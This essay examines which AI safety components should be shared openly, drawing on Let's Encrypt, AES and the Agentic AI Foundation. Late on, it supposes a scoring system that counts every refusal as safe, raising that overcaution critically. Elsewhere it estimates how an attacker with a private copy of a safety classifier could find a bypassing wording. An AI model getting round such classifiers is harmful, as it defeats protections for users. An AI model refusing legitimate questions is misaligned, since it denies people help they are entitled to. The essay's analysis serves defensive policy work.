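Before a browser opens an encrypted connection to a website, it checks a certificate confirming that the site's operator controls the address. According to *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019), the five largest certifiers charged an average of $178 a year in 2015 for a certificate covering one address. Installing the certificate often took more than an hour.

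Let's Encrypt began offering free certificates to the public that December. Software on the website requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt replies with a random value. The software puts the value in a file on the site, and Let's Encrypt checks that it is there. Because this is automated, each additional certificate costs almost nothing. The nonprofit that runs the service, the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), spent about $3 million in 2018, or roughly two cents for each address that had a valid Let's Encrypt certificate the following January.

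ISRG (2025) puts the encrypted share of page loads at 39% when Let's Encrypt began and over 95% today "in many parts of the world". Worldwide, according to ISRG's *10 years* (2025), the share rose from below 30% to about 80% in around five years and has stayed there. ISRG doesn't claim all the credit, and Google also pushed sites to encrypt by having Chrome label unencrypted pages "not secure" from 2018. But most sites that adopted Let's Encrypt had no encryption before, which suggests that price and effort had been holding them back.

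None of the five paid certifiers responded by charging less for a single-address certificate in 2019 than in 2015, and their average price rose to $185. Over 83% of the hundred most popular sites used certificates that also verify the organisation behind the site. Let's Encrypt doesn't issue these, so paid certifiers kept many of the biggest customers.

They did lose market share. Around the end of 2018, Let's Encrypt had 40.1% of the market and Sectigo had 34.7%, according to figures copied into the forum thread *18 % of top ten million sites have a certificate from Sectigo*. By November 2025, Let's Encrypt had 63.9% and Sectigo had 6.3%, according to W3Techs' *Usage statistics and market shares of SSL certificate authorities for websites* (2025). The sum of the squares of the five largest shares rose from about 3,000 to 4,700, so a free service made the market much more concentrated. This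 is less worrying than it sounds, because if Let's Encrypt started charging, websites could use the same open protocol to get certificates from another provider.

Let's Encrypt needed an incumbent's help to start. *Assessing SSL/TLS Certificate Centralization* (2025) points out that most browsers recognise only selected certifiers, and a newly accepted one may wait years before most devices have the update. ISRG considered buying an established certifier's trusted key, at an estimated $1 million to $8 million. Instead, IdenTrust, an existing certifier, agreed in 2014 to vouch for Let's Encrypt's certificates. Without a similar endorsement from a regulator or a large group of hospitals, even an excellent free AI safety test might do nothing for Pellow's sales.

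### A public contest for a cipher

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is a method of scrambling data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, began looking for a new standard in 1997 because the previous one was becoming easier to break. After a three-year open international competition, it chose a design by two Belgian cryptographers, which anyone may use for free.

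Publishing a cipher doesn't help an attacker much, because its security depends on a secret key that each user chooses. It helps defenders a good deal, since experts everywhere could try to break the candidate ciphers before anyone relied on them. A cipher is also more useful when many people use it, because two computers can exchange encrypted messages only if both support the same one.

NIST published an estimate that AES had brought $250 billion in economic benefits over twenty years. Schneier (2018), a cryptographer who had entered the AES competition, wrote in *AES Resulted in a $250-Billion Economic Benefit* that he had no idea how to begin assessing that figure. The same study's narrower estimate is easier to defend. It found that the 169 organisations that answered a survey gained about $8.9 billion, while NIST spent $127 million, as quoted in Schneier (2019), *Calculating the Benefits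 of the Advanced Encryption Standard*. Any such figure depends on a guess about what companies would have used instead of AES. But even if the respondents overstated their gains tenfold, their gains alone would be about seven times NIST's costs.

### What Volvo did with its patent

In the popular story, Volvo invented the three-point seat belt in 1959 and immediately gave the patent away because it decided the belt was worth more as a "free life saving tool" than as a source of income. The fact-checking website Truth or Fiction traced the quoted words to a 2013 British article.

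Volvo probably let competitors use its three-point seat belt design for free, but the date is uncertain. Volvo Cars' *3-point safety belt from Volvo*, written for the belt's fiftieth anniversary, says the company made the patent available "immediately" but cites no document from the time. Volvo Group's *The three points that saved one million lives* says other manufacturers could use the belt "without payment or claims". Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin*, a profile of the engineer who designed the belt, dates the decision to around 1963. The American patent was not issued until July 1962, so Volvo had no American patent to share before then.

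Public money also contributed to the belt. Vattenfall, Sweden's state power company, had developed a diagonal belt to protect its own drivers after carmakers told it that belts would frighten customers. Some Volvo models came with Vattenfall's belt as standard in 1958, and Vattenfall says the 1959 belt was based on its research. Volvo Group likewise writes in its history that Bohlin perfected a prototype somebody else had presented to the company. According to the Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention*, the office wasn't sure the design was new, because another three-point belt already existed. A competitor might therefore have found a way around the patent, so Volvo may have given up less than the story suggests.

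The seat belt meets most of the criteria. Volvo could let others use the drawings at no extra cost, publishing them doesn't make crashes more dangerous, and each carmaker paid to maintain its own version. But a belt doesn't work better when other drivers have one too, so common use adds little beyond cheaper parts. A free design also doesn't protect people who won't wear the belt. In West Germany, about 60% of people wore belts after the law required it, and the rate passed 90% only after fines began in 1984, according to the German patent office's *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*. Similarly, a free AI test won't protect patients if hospitals ignore the results.

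### Who controls an open project

Anyone can copy an open project, but a few companies may still decide how it develops. The Agentic AI Foundation is a good example because it publishes its prices. OpenAI (2025) announced the foundation in December 2025 as a fund within the Linux Foundation. Anthropic donated the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to outside tools and data. OpenAI donated AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents, and the payments company Block donated an agent called goose. OpenAI said the Linux Foundation would ensure that no single company was in control.

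Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* lists these fees for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation:

| Membership | Fee | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | Guaranteed board seat and full voting rights |
| Gold | $200,000 | May nominate someone for election to a shared board seat |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on staff numbers | May nominate people for committees |
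| Associate (nonprofits, universities and governments) | Free | No vote |

A company of sixty people that belonged to neither organisation would pay $10,000. It couldn't buy a Platinum place because the founders took all eight. Willison (2025), in *Agentic AI Foundation*, lists them: Amazon's cloud division AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. At $350,000 each, their fees come to $2.8 million, nearly what Let's Encrypt cost to run in 2018. Agentic AI Foundation (2026) named David Nalley of AWS as board chair in February. By August the foundation had 247 members, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026).

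When a participant on a web standards mailing list called the foundation's membership fees "a pay for access model", Cornejo (2025) replied in *Agentic AI Foundation* that such fees mostly pay administrators' salaries and that other standards bodies charge them too. Both were right, since the foundation needs staff but could charge large companies according to their size without guaranteeing them seats. Even paying members have had trouble taking part. Pineda (2026), writing for the foundation in *A Stronger Voice*, admitted that the route from wanting to contribute to doing so had "stayed foggy".

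The foundation doesn't have a moat, because it can't stop Pellow from using the Model Context Protocol. But its board approves new projects and influences the budget. If two groups offered competing formats for AI incident reports, the foundation's choice could determine which format hospitals came to expect.

The people who approve changes to the code may have more power than the board. If Garrick employed fifteen of the twenty people who could approve changes to a shared harness, it could delay Pellow's corrections for months. Limiting how many of them may work for one company would help. Let's Encrypt avoided some of this problem by taking its protocol to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an open standards body, where outside reviewers found weaknesses that led to changes in the protocol. Many independent programs now use the protocol, and none is the official one.

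An owner can also change a project's licence. In August 2023 the software company HashiCorp moved new versions of Terraform, a popular tool for managing computers, from an open-source licence to one that barred competing commercial products. Outsiders continued the last open version as OpenTofu, under the Linux Foundation. HashiCorp could change the licence because outside contributors had granted it broad rights over their code. If contributors to a shared AI harness keep their copyright, and the licence requires later versions to stay open, no company can make such a change without their consent.

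### The verdict on each component

Each AI component does better on some criteria than on others.

| Component | Cheap to share? | Better with common use? | Safe to publish? | Who should have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation harnesses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Everyone |
| Reporting formats | Yes | Yes | Yes | Everyone |
| Audit criteria | Yes | Yes | Yes | Everyone |
| Ordinary test items | Yes | Until models train on them | Yes | Everyone, once retired |
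| Safeguard models | Yes | Partly | For common harms | Everyone, but vetted parties for weapons and hacking |
| Incident reports | Yes | Yes | In summary, after a fix | Everyone, with details for vetted parties |
| Threat information | Yes | Yes | No | Vetted parties |
| Dangerous test items | Yes | Yes | No | Vetted parties |
| Usage data | No | Partly | No | The provider and its customer |

Evaluation harnesses and reporting formats are the easiest cases for openness. A hospital can compare two models properly only if the same software tested both, and a common format lets it read both reports without hiring a specialist. Free harnesses such as Inspect already exist, so the remaining work is mostly maintenance.

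Audit criteria should be public because developers need to know the rules to follow them. Some developers will prepare for the audit and do nothing more, but auditors can limit this by not revealing in advance which conversations they will check.

Ordinary test items lose their value when models train on them, so a neutral body should publish them only as it replaces them.

The value of dangerous test items, like that of encryption keys, depends on secrecy. Whoever holds them should give access to any tester that meets published security requirements, and Garrick should have no say in whether Pellow's tester qualifies.

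Safeguard models are a harder case. Suppose each new wording of a forbidden request has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting past a classifier. An attacker with a private copy can try 3,000 wordings overnight and has a 95% chance of finding one that works. If the attacker must use a provider's service that closes accounts after twenty blocked attempts, the chance falls to 2%. Yet without free classifiers, many small developers would have no protection at all. The benefit to them outweighs the help to attackers for classifiers that block hateful messages or careless medical advice, but not for classifiers that block requests about biological weapons, so their developers should share those only with companies that can keep them secure.

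An incident report explains what went wrong, and a summary is safe to publish once the developer has fixed the fault. Threat information covers attacks in progress, such as a new jailbreak or a group of linked accounts. Vetted developers need it within hours, long before it is safe to publish. Cybersecurity companies already make this distinction, publishing general advice and sharing attack details only within smaller groups. Small companies need a realistic way to join these groups, or threat information becomes another advantage for large ones.

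Usage data should stay private, although this gives Garrick a lasting advantage in detecting rare attacks. Each additional company that holds patients' conversations could leak them. Garrick can still remove the personal details from an attack and share the rest as threat information. Pellow would learn less from this than from the full records, but patients never agreed to let Pellow read those.

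### Free riders, blind spots and donors' habits

Opening components could reduce the money that goes into safety. If Pellow gets every test Garrick writes, Garrick may write fewer or keep its best ones secret. This is a serious objection to a general duty to publish, but a weaker one to opening tools that Garrick needs for its own models anyway. Outside users may even find faults in those tools that Garrick's staff missed. Paid certifiers also stayed in business alongside a free one by selling something extra. The objection is strongest for expensive test items such as unpublished software flaws, which can cost $100,000 each. Garrick won't buy those for its competitors, so someone else has to pay Garrick to buy them or buy them directly.

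Uniform tests can also give everyone the same blind spot. Suppose three developers' models share a fault, and each developer uses a different test that independently has a one in ten chance of missing it. The chance that all three tests miss the fault is one in a thousand. If the developers all use the same test, the chance is one in ten.

Let's Encrypt has had several of these shared faults. In January 2022 an error in its checks forced it to cancel about two million certificates. In May 2026 it stopped issuing certificates because some certificates linking its systems lacked newly required information, according to the website-management company mySites.guru (2026). *The delicate art of cryptographic maintenance* (2026), from APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, traces errors on a few APNIC websites partly to a change in Let's Encrypt's default settings.

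Common tools attract more people who look for faults. In 2018 the researcher Franz Rosén found that one of Let's Encrypt's checks was unsafe on many shared web hosts, where a customer might obtain a certificate for someone else's site. Let's Encrypt disabled the check at once and later replaced it. A private test with the same kind of error could have stayed in use for years. The sensible compromise is for auditors to share the software that runs the tests but vary the questions. A regulator could require each auditor to add some tests of its own to the common set.

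Donated tools also reflect what the donor needed. AGENTS.md began as a solution to a problem with OpenAI's own coding agent. Let's Encrypt limited its certificates to 90 days partly to encourage automatic renewal, and the industry-wide maximum will fall to 47 days by 2029. Short lifetimes improve security but make more work for anyone who still installs certificates by hand. Helme (2026) found that the most common lifetime among certificates from DigiCert, a paid certifier, was 199 days, just under the 200-day limit that began in March.

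An AI test could favour its donor more directly. Suppose Garrick donated a scoring system that counted every refusal as safe. Pellow's model would lose points for giving useful answers to doctors' questions about large doses. A neutral steward could correct the scoring, but only if someone noticed the problem and the steward's board didn't depend on Garrick. The process NIST used to choose AES offers better protection, because NIST invited competing designs and compared them in public. That process took three years, which is too long for an AI test, but a three-month contest between several scoring systems would still reveal assumptions that nobody questions in a single donated system.

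Donors also choose what not to contribute. Willison would most like the Agentic AI Foundation to take on a specification for the format software uses to send requests to OpenAI's models. Dozens of companies have copied that format in slightly incompatible ways. Providers have no obvious reason to fund a common specification, since it would make it easier for customers to switch between them.

### Who pays for the maintenance

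Shared tools are hard to fund even when everybody wants them. Suppose a harness costs $3 million a year to maintain and is worth $1 million a year to each of six developers. It is worth $6 million to them together, but any developer that paid the whole bill would lose $2 million. If they split the bill equally, each pays $500,000 and comes out $500,000 ahead, but each would do better still by letting the other five pay.

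An industry levy solves this by making everyone contribute. It should depend on revenue, since an equal charge would be another fixed cost. If the developers together earn $60 billion, $3 million is 0.005% of their revenue, and a company with Pellow's revenue of $200 million would owe $10,000. Developers might still press the fund to support easy tests, so an independent board should decide how to spend the money, and a larger payment shouldn't bring more votes.

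Government institutes are better suited to dangerous test items, which need secure buildings and staff with clearances. They can also pay for work that brings no company an advantage, as NIST did with AES. But their budgets depend on politics, and a single government's institute may not satisfy foreign buyers. Another option is to give grants to an independent project. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, for example, gave ISRG €1 million to prepare Let's Encrypt for quantum computers, which may one day break today's certificates.

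Philanthropy and voluntary sponsorship can start a project before any government agrees to it. Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Cisco, Akamai and IdenTrust did this for Let's Encrypt. Corporate sponsors supplied 83% of ISRG's funding in 2018. In the first ten months of 2025, sponsorship made up 40% of its income, grants 24% and contributions 23%, so ISRG seems to depend less on companies now, although the categories may not match exactly. But donors forget about a service that works, and ISRG worries that people will take Let's Encrypt for granted. An AI harness would also have far fewer users to ask for donations.

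Procurement can create demand for an open tool and pay for part of it. The federal government adopted AES for its own systems, and private companies then adopted it voluntarily. A group of hospitals could require every supplier to report test results in an open format and add 1% to each contract for the format's upkeep, or $4,000 on a $400,000 contract with Pellow. The contract should name the format and accept results from any competent tester, because requiring Garrick's testing service would give Garrick the guaranteed demand that a moat depends on.
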